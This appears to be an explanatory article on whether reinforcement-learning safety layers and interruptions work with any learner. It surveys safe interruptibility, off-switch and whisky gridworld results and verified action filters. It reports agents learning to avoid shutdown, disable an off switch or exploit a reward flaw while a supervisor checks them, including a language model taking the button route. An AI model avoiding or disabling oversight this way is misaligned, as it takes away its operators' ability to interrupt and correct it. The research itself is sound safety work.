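# Testing whether a safety mechanism works with any learning algorithm

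## What it means for a safety layer to work with any learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Engineers have used it to play board games, fly drones and steer simulated cars. An agent that learns this way will try dangerous actions, and it may keep taking them after training ends. One remedy is a safety layer, a component outside the learning algorithm that checks the agent's actions and can block, replace or penalise the dangerous ones. Researchers also call it a shield, a safety filter or run time assurance.

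Because the layer sits outside the learning algorithm, designers often present it as compatible with any algorithm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes an early and careful version of this claim, saying that its guarantees do not depend on the choice of algorithm, "to an extent to be described precisely". *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) still qualifies the claim, saying that a layer that corrects actions after the agent has chosen them fits any algorithm, but that the corrections may bias what the agent learns. The need for such conditions comes from what a learning algorithm does with an action.

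### How an agent learns

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, which for a drone might be its position and speed, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much less. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

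Many algorithms also estimate a value function, which predicts the return from a given state. The most relevant version here, $Q(s,a)$, predicts the return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as usual.

The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know the probabilities in advance and has to learn from experience.

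A training run turns an untrained policy into a finished one, often over hundreds of thousands of steps. The starting weights of the neural networks, the exploratory actions and the starting position of each episode all involve random choices, which are fixed by a number called the seed. The same algorithm on the same task can produce a good policy with one seed and a useless one with another, so good results from a single run are only weak evidence that a safety layer works.

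### Six learners

The learner is the algorithm that updates the policy. Three properties of a learner matter to a safety layer. An on-policy learner uses only data that its current policy produced, while an off-policy learner can also use data from other policies, including older versions of its own policy. Some learners need a small set of discrete actions, while others output continuous quantities such as motor torque. The learner's policy may be random, drawing its action from a probability distribution, or deterministic.

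Q-learning keeps a table of $Q(s,a)$ for discrete actions. After each step it moves the entry for the action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $s'$ the new state. The maximum makes it off-policy, since the target assumes the best next action whatever the agent really does next.

Sarsa keeps the same kind of table, but its target uses the value of the agent's actual next action instead of the maximum value, even when that action is an exploratory mistake. This makes Sarsa on-policy, and it means that a safety layer that changes the next action can also change the target.

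DQN, short for deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. It is off-policy and learns from stored past steps. It usually takes the action with the highest value, with some random actions for exploration. Because it compares the values of all available actions, it needs a discrete set of actions.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) directly adjusts a stochastic policy over discrete or continuous actions. It collects a batch of steps, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. Because PPO is on-policy, it then discards the batch.

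SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy and, in its usual form, handles continuous actions. Its policy is stochastic, and its objective includes a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, which keeps the agent exploring.

TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is also off-policy and uses continuous actions, but its policy gives one action for each state. To explore, the algorithm adds noise to that action during training. It trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to limit overestimation.

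### Where the layer acts

Without a safety layer, the policy's chosen action goes straight to the environment. Adding a layer makes it necessary to distinguish the proposed action, which the policy chose, from the executed action, which the environment received after the layer acted. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts layers by whether they get from the proposed action to the executed one by replacing, projecting or masking.

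Suppose a motor accepts any torque from −10 to 10, the safety layer has determined that only torques from −5 to 5 are safe in the current state, and the policy outputs 8.

- A replacing layer throws the 8 away and substitutes a safe action that need not resemble it. This could be a random draw from the safe range, say −2, or the output of a fixed backup controller, say 0.
- A projecting layer executes the safe action nearest to the proposal, which is 5.
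- A masking layer acts before the choice. If the motor had a menu of −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, the layer would strike out −10 and 10 and the policy would choose among the rest. A continuous range has no items to strike out, so Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the whole range into the safe one. An output of 8, four fifths of the way to the old limit, becomes a torque of 4, four fifths of the way to the new one.

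Replacement, projection and masking differ in what they are compatible with. Replacement works on any output that the layer can check. Projection needs a way to measure the distance between actions, which a set such as "brake, turn left, do nothing" may not have. Masking needs a learner that can accept the mask. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) notes that PPO and DQN have masked versions. Masking can be hard to add to a learner that has no such version.

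The layer's safety rules come from a source other than the learner. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. Water can flow in at up to two litres a second, so their layer forbids opening the valve once the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve could close again. Before training, they compute this rule from a safety specification and a coarse model of the tank, without using the learning algorithm.

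### The recorded action

The layer may not be fully external, because a learner needs training data, and once the layer has changed an action, somebody must decide which action to write down, called the recorded action. Suppose the environment returned a reward of 3 after the projecting layer above turned 8 into 5. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step, shown here with a penalty of 1 where one applies.

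| What the learner receives | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 8 | 3 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 8 | 2 |
| Executed action | 5 | 3 |
| Both, as two entries | 8 and 5 | 2 and 3 |

The learner learns something different from each of these entries. If a learner that estimates $Q$ records 8 with a reward of 3, it comes to value a torque of 8 as highly as a torque of 5. That is correct with the layer in place, since proposing 8 produces 5, but it gives the agent no reason to stop proposing 8. Alshiekh and colleagues describe this option and accept that the layer must stay on after training. The penalty pushes the policy away from 8, though they warn that the finished policy may still contain unsafe actions. Recording the executed action accurately describes what the motor did and what followed, but gives the learner no evidence about 8.

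Recording the executed action causes a further problem for PPO. Its update compares each recorded action's probability under the policy that collected the data with its probability under the revised policy. This calculation assumes that the collecting policy chose the action, which is false when the record contains a 5 that came from the layer. DQN, SAC and TD3 can learn from actions that another policy chose, so a corrected action is less of a problem for them.

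Published advice differs on which action to record. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action the layer chose, whatever the kind of learner. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the executed action alone only for off-policy learners. The narrower advice looks right, given what happened to PPO in the pendulum experiment below. Although the layer appears to be external to the learner, it affects the learner's updates through the choice of recorded action. "The same layer" around two learners may therefore mean the same safety check with different training data, or the same training data with a different effect on each learner's updates.

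### Three claims in one

"Works with any learner" can mean that the system never breaks the stated safety constraint while the layer is active, that the layer does not harm learning, or that the agent behaves acceptably once the layer is removed. These claims rest on quite different arguments, and testing them requires quite different evidence.

Safety while the layer is active has the best theoretical support. Suppose the system starts in a safe state, the layer's model covers everything the real system can do, and every safe state offers at least one action that is sure to lead to another safe state. If the layer allows only such actions, the system stays safe whatever the learner proposes. This argument assumes nothing about the learner, so it holds for PPO, Q-learning and an agent that acts at random. Testing with several learners can help check the premises and the code, because different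 learners steer the system into different states and one may reach a gap in the model that another does not.

The argument weakens when the layer allows some risk. Koenighofer and colleagues give an example in which the chance of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 10%. Taking a certain risky action once stays within that limit. Their layer permits the action whenever the agent could still meet the limit by being careful from then on. It repeats this check from scratch at every step, so it permits the action every time, and an agent that always takes the action exceeds the limit even with the layer on. The number of violations under such a layer therefore depends on the policy, and so on the learner.

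The argument that a layer does not harm learning also starts from theory. A layer with fixed rules, together with its environment, forms another MDP, in which proposing 8 has the effect of 5. Koenighofer and colleagues conclude that a learner which converges on MDPs will also converge with the layer in place. This requires that the layer's rules not change during training. If the layer has a memory, as the water-tank layer must in order to count the seconds since the valve last moved, the learner may need to see that memory, because otherwise the same action in the same visible state can have different effects. Alshiekh and colleagues list access to the layer's state among their assumptions. Convergence in the long run also does not determine how good the policy will be when the training budget runs out. In practice, a layer may speed up learning by keeping the agent out of useless regions,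 or slow it down by keeping the agent from states it would have learned from.

Behaviour after removal matters only if someone intends to remove the layer, or if it might fail. One good reason to remove a layer, given in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), is that it relies on resources available only in training, such as heavy online planning. Dependence means that safe or successful behaviour disappears with the layer. A simple test for it is to compare how the finished policy behaves with the layer on and with it off.

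Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues ran this comparison on 880 trained agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). In one task, the agent had to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright for 200 steps, and the episode ended if the pendulum left that range. The safety layer simulated each torque the agent proposed, followed by up to 100 steps under a simple backup controller. If the simulated pendulum left the safe range, the backup controller took over for that step. The researchers trained agents from ten seeds for each configuration and tested every finished policy 100 times. The highest possible return was 1,000.

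| Learner and training set-up | Return, layer on | Steps, layer on | Return, layer off | Steps, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no layer in training | 988 | 200 | 987 | 200 |
| PPO, proposed action recorded | 988 | 200 | 988 | 200 |
| PPO, executed action recorded | 851 | 200 | 307 | 65 |
| SAC, no layer in training | 983 | 200 | 983 | 200 |
| SAC, executed action recorded | 985 | 200 | 985 | 200 |

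When PPO was trained with the executed action recorded, every test episode with the layer on lasted the full 200 steps, so safety while active was perfect. But learning suffered. The return was 137 points below that of PPO trained without a layer, and the layer still intervened on about 28 of the 200 steps, an intervention rate of roughly 14%. With the layer off, the pendulum left the safe range after 65 steps on average, with wide variation between episodes. The number of violations under the layer would not have revealed these problems.

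SAC's performance did not drop with the same layer and the same recording rule. Statisticians call a difference like this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the layer depends on the learner. Hamilton and colleagues list a discount factor of 0 for PPO on this task and 0.99 for SAC, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of on-policy versus off-policy learning. The comparison within PPO is better controlled, because the layer, the task and the learner's settings stayed the same, and the damage appeared when the recorded action changed from the proposed one to the executed one.

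Developers make a similar claim for guardrails, which are safety layers around a language model or an agent that runs on one. They suggest that a single guardrail can check the inputs, outputs or tool calls of any model. A low rate of harmful output with the guardrail on does not show how much useful work it blocks or what the model would do without it.

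## Interruptions and overrides change what some learners learn

Q-learning and Sarsa are simple enough that we can predict from their update rules alone how they will respond when something overrides the agent's actions. Orseau and Armstrong worked out the first such predictions in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They considered a human operator with a stop button and an agent that might learn to keep the operator from using it.

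In one example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, which earns 0. This lowers the expected reward for carrying a box from 1 to 0.5, so a robot that learns from this experience will stay indoors, even though carrying boxes is the more important job and the operator only wanted to keep the robot dry.

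### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy and not as part of the task. This makes it a replacing safety layer with three components. A function $I(s)$ determines whether to interrupt in state $s$. An interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ supplies the actions in the meantime, such as backing away from a cliff. A number $\theta_t$ between 0 and 1 is the probability that an interruption takes effect at step $t$ once $I$ calls for it. If the agent's own policy is $\pi$, the executed action has the distribution

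$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1-\theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task despite continued interruptions during training. For every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, this must happen under at least one sequence of $\theta_t$ that rises to 1. The agent ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

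This definition does not require the policy to be safe without the operator. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function. If the reward function favours a dangerous action that the layer blocks, a safely interruptible learner will keep proposing that action. Safe interruptibility therefore concerns how the layer affects learning, and does not prevent the learner from depending on the layer, a problem other researchers have measured in deep learning agents.

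Q-learning is safely interruptible. Each update changes the entry for the executed action $a$ in state $s$. Given $s$ and $a$, the reward and the next state do not depend on who chose $a$, and the maximum in the update target does not depend on what the agent does next. Interruptions therefore change how often each entry is updated, but not the target. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call an update rule with this independence "neutral".

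Sarsa is not safely interruptible, because its target uses the next executed action, which may be the operator's. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action $b$ gives 0.9 and leaves the agent in state 1. In state 2, $a$ also gives 1, but an interruption forces $b$, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always taking $a$ has a value of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, and staying in state 1 with $b$ has a value of 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the value of $a$ in state 1 drops to 1.75 or less, so Sarsa learns to stay in state 1, where there are no interruptions.

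A slightly modified version called Safe-Sarsa fixes this by drawing the next action in the target afresh from the agent's own policy. The agent still carries out the interruption, but the interruption no longer enters the target.

The proofs rest on conditions that a working safety layer may not meet. The learner must keep a table of values for a task with finitely many states and actions, and every state must be reachable from every other. Rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploration fades to nothing. Interruptions get in the way of this, because the agent never tries an action that the layer always blocks. For this reason $\theta_t$ has to start below 1. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is

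$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{c}{\log t}, \qquad \theta_t = 1 - \frac{c'}{\log t},$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability of a random exploratory action and the constants $c$ and $c'$ are at most 1. With $c' = 1$, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that such schedules are very slow. They add that the schedules cover the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may work in practice.

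The water-tank layer of Alshiekh and colleagues blocks every forbidden action, so it fails the exploration condition. The table entry for a forbidden action never changes from its starting value, and Q-learning may select that meaningless value when it takes the maximum over actions.

The guarantee also assumes that only one agent is learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely to prevent this, although Bob never touches the controls.

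### The off-switch and whisky tasks

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides a stop-button test that other researchers can run. Its environments are small grids on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent loses 1 point per step and usually gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In the off-switch task, the way to the goal runs through a corridor cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. Pressing a button disables the freezing. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42, while the route past the button takes 12 steps and returns 38. A frozen episode scores about −100, so the direct route averages roughly −29, and an agent that maximises reward should press the button. The designers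 want it to leave the button alone, so they score only the episodes without an interruption, in which the direct route scores 4 points higher.

In the whisky task, a flask of whisky stands on the direct path to the goal. Drinking the whisky earns 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its later actions are random and it takes much longer to reach the goal. Here the agent should take into account that its actions will be overridden and walk around the flask.

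Leike and colleagues trained two deep learners for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy learner that, like PPO, adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, ignored the button, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But Rainbow ignored it only because the researchers changed their code to record the executed action instead of the proposed one.

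The whisky task doesn't apply to A2C because A2C has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise. Leike and colleagues instead ran Rainbow with its usual Q-learning target and again with a Sarsa target. The Q-learning version drank the whisky and the Sarsa version avoided it. This comparison is better controlled than A2C against Rainbow because it changes only the update rule.

A smaller change to the target had a similar effect. Rainbow's target normally adds the rewards from several steps to a value estimate. With three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the sum included rewards from actions it took while drunk. Leike and colleagues used a single step to keep the learner fully off-policy.

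They trained each learner with 20 seeds and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. Their plots show averages over the remaining 15 runs, so they do not show whether every run behaved the same way.

These results date from 2017, but researchers still use the tasks. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on text versions of all nine environments in the suite. On the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, about the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption cell on purpose because it mistook the cell for an item to collect. All four models scored near the maximum on the whisky task.

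Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on the same two tasks. With a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently, Claude took the route past the button, and both models drank the whisky. The prompts may explain why the whisky results differ from Çağatan and Zhao's. Gallego told the models that the flask was an item worth 5 points, while Çağatan and Zhao did not describe the rewards. These tests did not update the models' weights, so they provide no evidence about Q-learning or Sarsa. They do show that an agent can score well on the off-switch task without being indifferent to interruption in the intended sense.

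### A model of overridden actions

Leike and colleagues put the contrast between their learners down to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation fails. They used an extension of the MDP that they call a modified-action Markov decision process, or MAMDP:

$$\widetilde{\mathcal{M}} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_S, P_A, R, \gamma).$$

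The model extends an ordinary MDP, which has states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and probabilities $P_S(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state. It adds $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. If nothing interferes, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ equals $\pi(a \mid s)$.

The model covers masks, damaged motors and whisky. Because $P_A$ depends on the whole policy and not only on a proposed action, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network, or tests the policy in a simulation, before letting it act.

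Langlois and Everitt compare Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa. All three record the executed action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and then move $Q(s,a)$ towards a target. The targets differ only in which next action $a'$ they use.

| Learner | Update target | Source of $a'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | the highest value in the table |
| Virtual Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$ | the policy, $a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$ |
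| Empirical Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$ | the executed action, $a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')$ |

Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa uses the same repair as Safe-Sarsa.

Given $s$ and the executed action $a$, the reward and the next state depend on $R$ and $P_S$, not on $P_A$. An override can therefore affect the target only through $a'$.

For Q-learning, even that path is closed. When its updates settle down, the table satisfies

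$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over possible next states. This is the equation for optimal values in the MDP without overrides, and it has only one solution. Q-learning therefore ends up with the policy that would be best if nothing ever overrode it.

Virtual Sarsa reaches the same table as Q-learning. It takes $a'$ from the policy before any override. As exploration fades, the policy comes to choose the action with the highest value, so $Q(s',a')$ becomes the maximum and the equation becomes the one for Q-learning.

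With Empirical Sarsa, $P_A$ stays in the equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

This is the true return from executing $a$ now and facing overrides from then on. But the agent still picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$, ignoring the chance that this action will be overridden.

Suppose a move gives no immediate reward and leads to a state with two actions, worth 10 and 5. In that state, a supervisor replaces the better action with the worse one nine times out of ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both value the move at $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Empirical Sarsa values it at $0.9 \times (0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 5) = 4.95$. If the agent also had the option of a detour worth 7, it would take the detour only if it learned with Empirical Sarsa.

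The convergence proofs again require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, but Langlois and Everitt point out that ordinary random exploration does not guarantee this when something can override the exploratory action. Empirical Sarsa needs a further condition, because its equations may have no solution. In one constructed task, an override applies only when the policy is certain to choose action 3. Action 3 has the highest value while the policy still has some chance of choosing another action, but the override makes it worth less than action 1 once the policy is certain to choose it. No policy is best by its own values, so the equations have no solution for the learner to converge to.

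Some learners maximise reward directly, without estimating values. An evolution strategy, for example, tries many variations of a policy, measures the total reward of each, and moves towards those that earned the most. It makes no assumption about where the next action comes from. Since the total reward comes from the executed actions, any effect an override has on reward also affects which policies the strategy favours. The policy that maximises this total is by definition the best one for the task with overrides included.

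An agent could avoid overrides by moving to states where they are less restrictive, for instance by disabling an off switch, or by changing its policy so that it does not trigger them. Langlois and Everitt find that direct reward maximisation creates an incentive to do both, Empirical Sarsa creates only an incentive to move to other states, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa create neither incentive. They infer these incentives from causal diagrams. *Discovering Agents* (2022) questions this method because the same diagram can support different conclusions. It also redraws the MAMDP diagram, because the original could suggest that the agent sees the result of an override before it acts. These objections do not affect the results about what each learner converges to, which follow from the equations.

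### The same policy in every run

Langlois and Everitt tested the predictions on a small task called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and ends up with the other option 10% of the time. It can then complete the job properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the job earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points.

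They trained each learner 100 times for ten million steps. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task, leaving out exploration.

| Policy | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended by the designer | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |
| Learned by Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Learned by Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
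| Learned by Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa correctly learn that exploiting in reality gives a reward of 3 if executed. They value the choice of reality at $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$, and the supervisor then aborts the attempt to exploit. Empirical Sarsa takes the abort into account in its first choice, so it prefers the simulation. It exploits there because its table records the extra point for exploiting but not the connection between exploiting and the aborts in reality. The evolution strategy adapted its policy to the supervisor's check and earned the most reward of the four learners.

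The three table-based learners all began with the intended policy because of how the software broke ties, and training then moved them to policies that earned less. Langlois and Everitt still consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable of the four, because their repeated attempts to exploit the flaw in the reward function make it obvious to the supervisor. That advantage depends on the supervisor noticing the attempts and fixing the reward function. If the supervisor left, both agents would actually exploit the flaw.

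Langlois and Everitt also ran the four learners on the off-switch and whisky tasks, with 15 runs per learner in their plots.

| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Langlois and Everitt modified both of the original tasks. They added a cell to the off-switch grid so that interruptions would not depend on the agent's history. They also shrank the whisky grid from 6 by 3 cells to 4 by 2, and biased the drunken actions away from the goal because random movement does little to hinder the agent on such a small grid. Q-learning still behaved as Rainbow had on both original tasks, and Empirical Sarsa avoided the whisky, as the Sarsa version of Rainbow had.

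The evidence from these two tasks is slightly messier than the evidence from Simulation-Oversight. The appendix reports 10 runs per learner instead of 15, with the same final behaviour in all 10. On the off-switch task, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate of 0.1. They used it because learning the disadvantage of a permanent interruption was extremely slow with the shrinking rate that the theory requires.

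Whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how it responds to overrides. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy are both on-policy but behave differently on Simulation-Oversight.

A further experiment added REINFORCE, an early on-policy method that adjusts the policy directly. The agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The more probability the policy gave an action, the less likely an override made it. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the action with reward 1 and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly proposed the action with reward −1 and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals about evenly between the actions with rewards 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE to later work, so their theory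 does not readily predict how PPO, which also adjusts its policy directly, would behave.

In the 100 runs on Simulation-Oversight, Empirical Sarsa always chose the simulation, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa always chose reality. Because the results were the same on every seed, this interaction between layer and learner is not due to chance. The three learners had the same exploration rate and the same rule for the learning rate, so the difference comes from the update target. This comparison isolates the cause better than the one between PPO and SAC on the pendulum, where the discount factor also differed.

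### Why indifference to the off switch leads to whisky

In both gridworld tasks, after the agent enters a certain cell, something else decides many of its actions. People want the agent to disregard this when an operator causes it and avoid it when whisky does, but the update rule doesn't distinguish between the two causes. A learner whose target leaves out overrides treats the interruption cell like any other, so it has no reason to press the button. It also treats the whisky as 5 extra points with no drawback, because its target assumes that a drunk agent can still walk straight to the goal. A learner whose target includes overrides learns that both interruptions and whisky reduce its later reward, so it presses the button and avoids the whisky.

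Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can get the desired behaviour on both tasks by choosing which action to record for each. If the whisky task records the proposed action, the random stumbling counts as part of that action's effect. Proposing "right" while drunk usually leads somewhere else, so Q-learning assigns low values to being drunk. Work on safety filters does the same when it treats overrides as part of the environment's dynamics. The off-switch task needs to record the executed action instead, as Leike and colleagues found with Rainbow.

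Recording the proposed action turns an override into ordinary environment dynamics only if the override depends only on the current state and what the policy does in that state. This fails in Simulation-Oversight, where the supervisor reacts to what the policy would do in a different state. The designer also has to know in advance which overrides are supervision and which are damage, and set up the training data accordingly.

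## Verified action filters tested on five algorithms

A designer can treat an override as part of the environment only if it depends solely on the current state and the policy's action there. Verified action filters meet this condition because they execute an action only after a calculation has proved it safe in the current state, regardless of what the policy would do in other states. Krasowski and colleagues tested these filters with five deep reinforcement learning algorithms, using several ways of changing the action and of recording it.

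### Why the proof leaves out the learner

The proof starts from the set of safe states $\mathcal{S}_s$, in which the system meets its safety constraint. A safety function then classifies every action in every state:

$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the calculation verifies } a \text{ as safe in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The verified safe action set is $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s) = \{a : \varphi(s,a) = 1\}$. It may leave out some actions that are in fact safe, but it must never include an unsafe one. An action belongs to the set only if every state $s'$ that could follow it satisfies

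$$s' \in \mathcal{S}_s \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{A}_\varphi(s') \neq \emptyset.$$

Requiring $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s')$ to be non-empty rules out traps, such as a car heading at full speed for a wall ten metres away. The car has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

Safety now follows by induction. Suppose the current state has at least one verified action and the layer executes one. By the definition of $\varphi$, the next state is safe and also has a verified action, so the layer can repeat the step. Therefore, if the first state of an episode has a verified action, every later state is safe, whatever actions are proposed.

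Krasowski and colleagues computed a control invariant set in advance, because checking the whole future at every step would take too long. This is a set of safe states from which some action always keeps the system inside the set, despite any disturbance within stated limits. To check an action, the layer computes a region containing every state the system could reach by the next step, and accepts the action if the whole region lies inside the set. If the set allowed tilts of up to 0.30 radians, for example, the layer would accept an action leading to a tilt of 0.25 ± 0.04 and reject one leading to 0.28 ± 0.04.

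The proof assumes that the model covers the real system and that sensors measure its state within known error limits. In the experiments, the simulator drew disturbances from the same range that the layer assumed. A violation would therefore have revealed a mistake in the code or the calculation, but the experiments could not test whether the model covered the real system.

### Replacement, projection and masking as formulas

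Let $a$ be the proposed action and $\tilde a$ the executed one. A replacing layer computes

$$\tilde a = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\psi(s)$ is either a random draw from $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)$ or the output of a failsafe controller. Since $\psi$ depends only on the state, all the rejected proposals in a state have the same consequences on average.

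A projecting layer solves an optimisation problem:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1.$$

For discrete actions, a masking layer sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the rest:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

If the policy assigned probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 to the torques −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, masking −10 and 10 would raise the probabilities of −5, 0 and 5 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

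Masking works only with a learner that accepts a mask. To accept one, DQN must use $\mathcal{A}_\varphi$ instead of the full set of actions in its random exploration, its choice of the best action and the maximum in its update target. Restricting the maximum also removes a problem that the water-tank layer caused for Q-learning, because the learner no longer uses the meaningless initial value of an action it can never try.

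For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues describe their squeezing method as the first form of masking. With $\mathcal{A}$ as the full range, its formula is:

$$\tilde a = (a - \min \mathcal{A})\,\frac{\max \mathcal{A}_\varphi - \min \mathcal{A}_\varphi}{\max \mathcal{A} - \min \mathcal{A}} + \min \mathcal{A}_\varphi.$$

Both ranges must be boxes with the same centre. If the safe torques ran from −2 to 9 on a motor with a full range of −10 to 10, the layer could allow only torques from −2 to 2, and the agent would lose most of its safe options.

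These layers also change how the agent explores. Random replacement spreads the probability of rejected proposals evenly over the safe set. Projection concentrates it on the boundary of that set, so the agent tries boundary actions far more often than its policy alone would select them. Continuous masking rescales the policy's distribution but keeps its shape.

### Four ways to record a step

The four recording options from the motor example have names in this literature. Each is a tuple of state, action, next state and reward, where $p$ is a negative number used as a penalty.

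| Name | What the learner receives after a correction |
|---|---|
| Naive | $(s,\ a,\ s',\ r)$ |
| Adaption penalty | $(s,\ a,\ s',\ r + p)$ |
| Safe action | $(s,\ \tilde a,\ s',\ r)$ |
| Both | $(s,\ a,\ s',\ r + p)$ and $(s,\ \tilde a,\ s',\ r)$ |

Designers have not settled on one of these approaches. Of the 20 earlier general-purpose methods listed in a survey by Krasowski and colleagues, eight use the naive tuple, six add a penalty and two record the executed action. The other four either fit none of these categories or leave the choice unspecified.

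In PPO, the safe action tuple upsets the comparison between the old policy and the new one, which takes the form of a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

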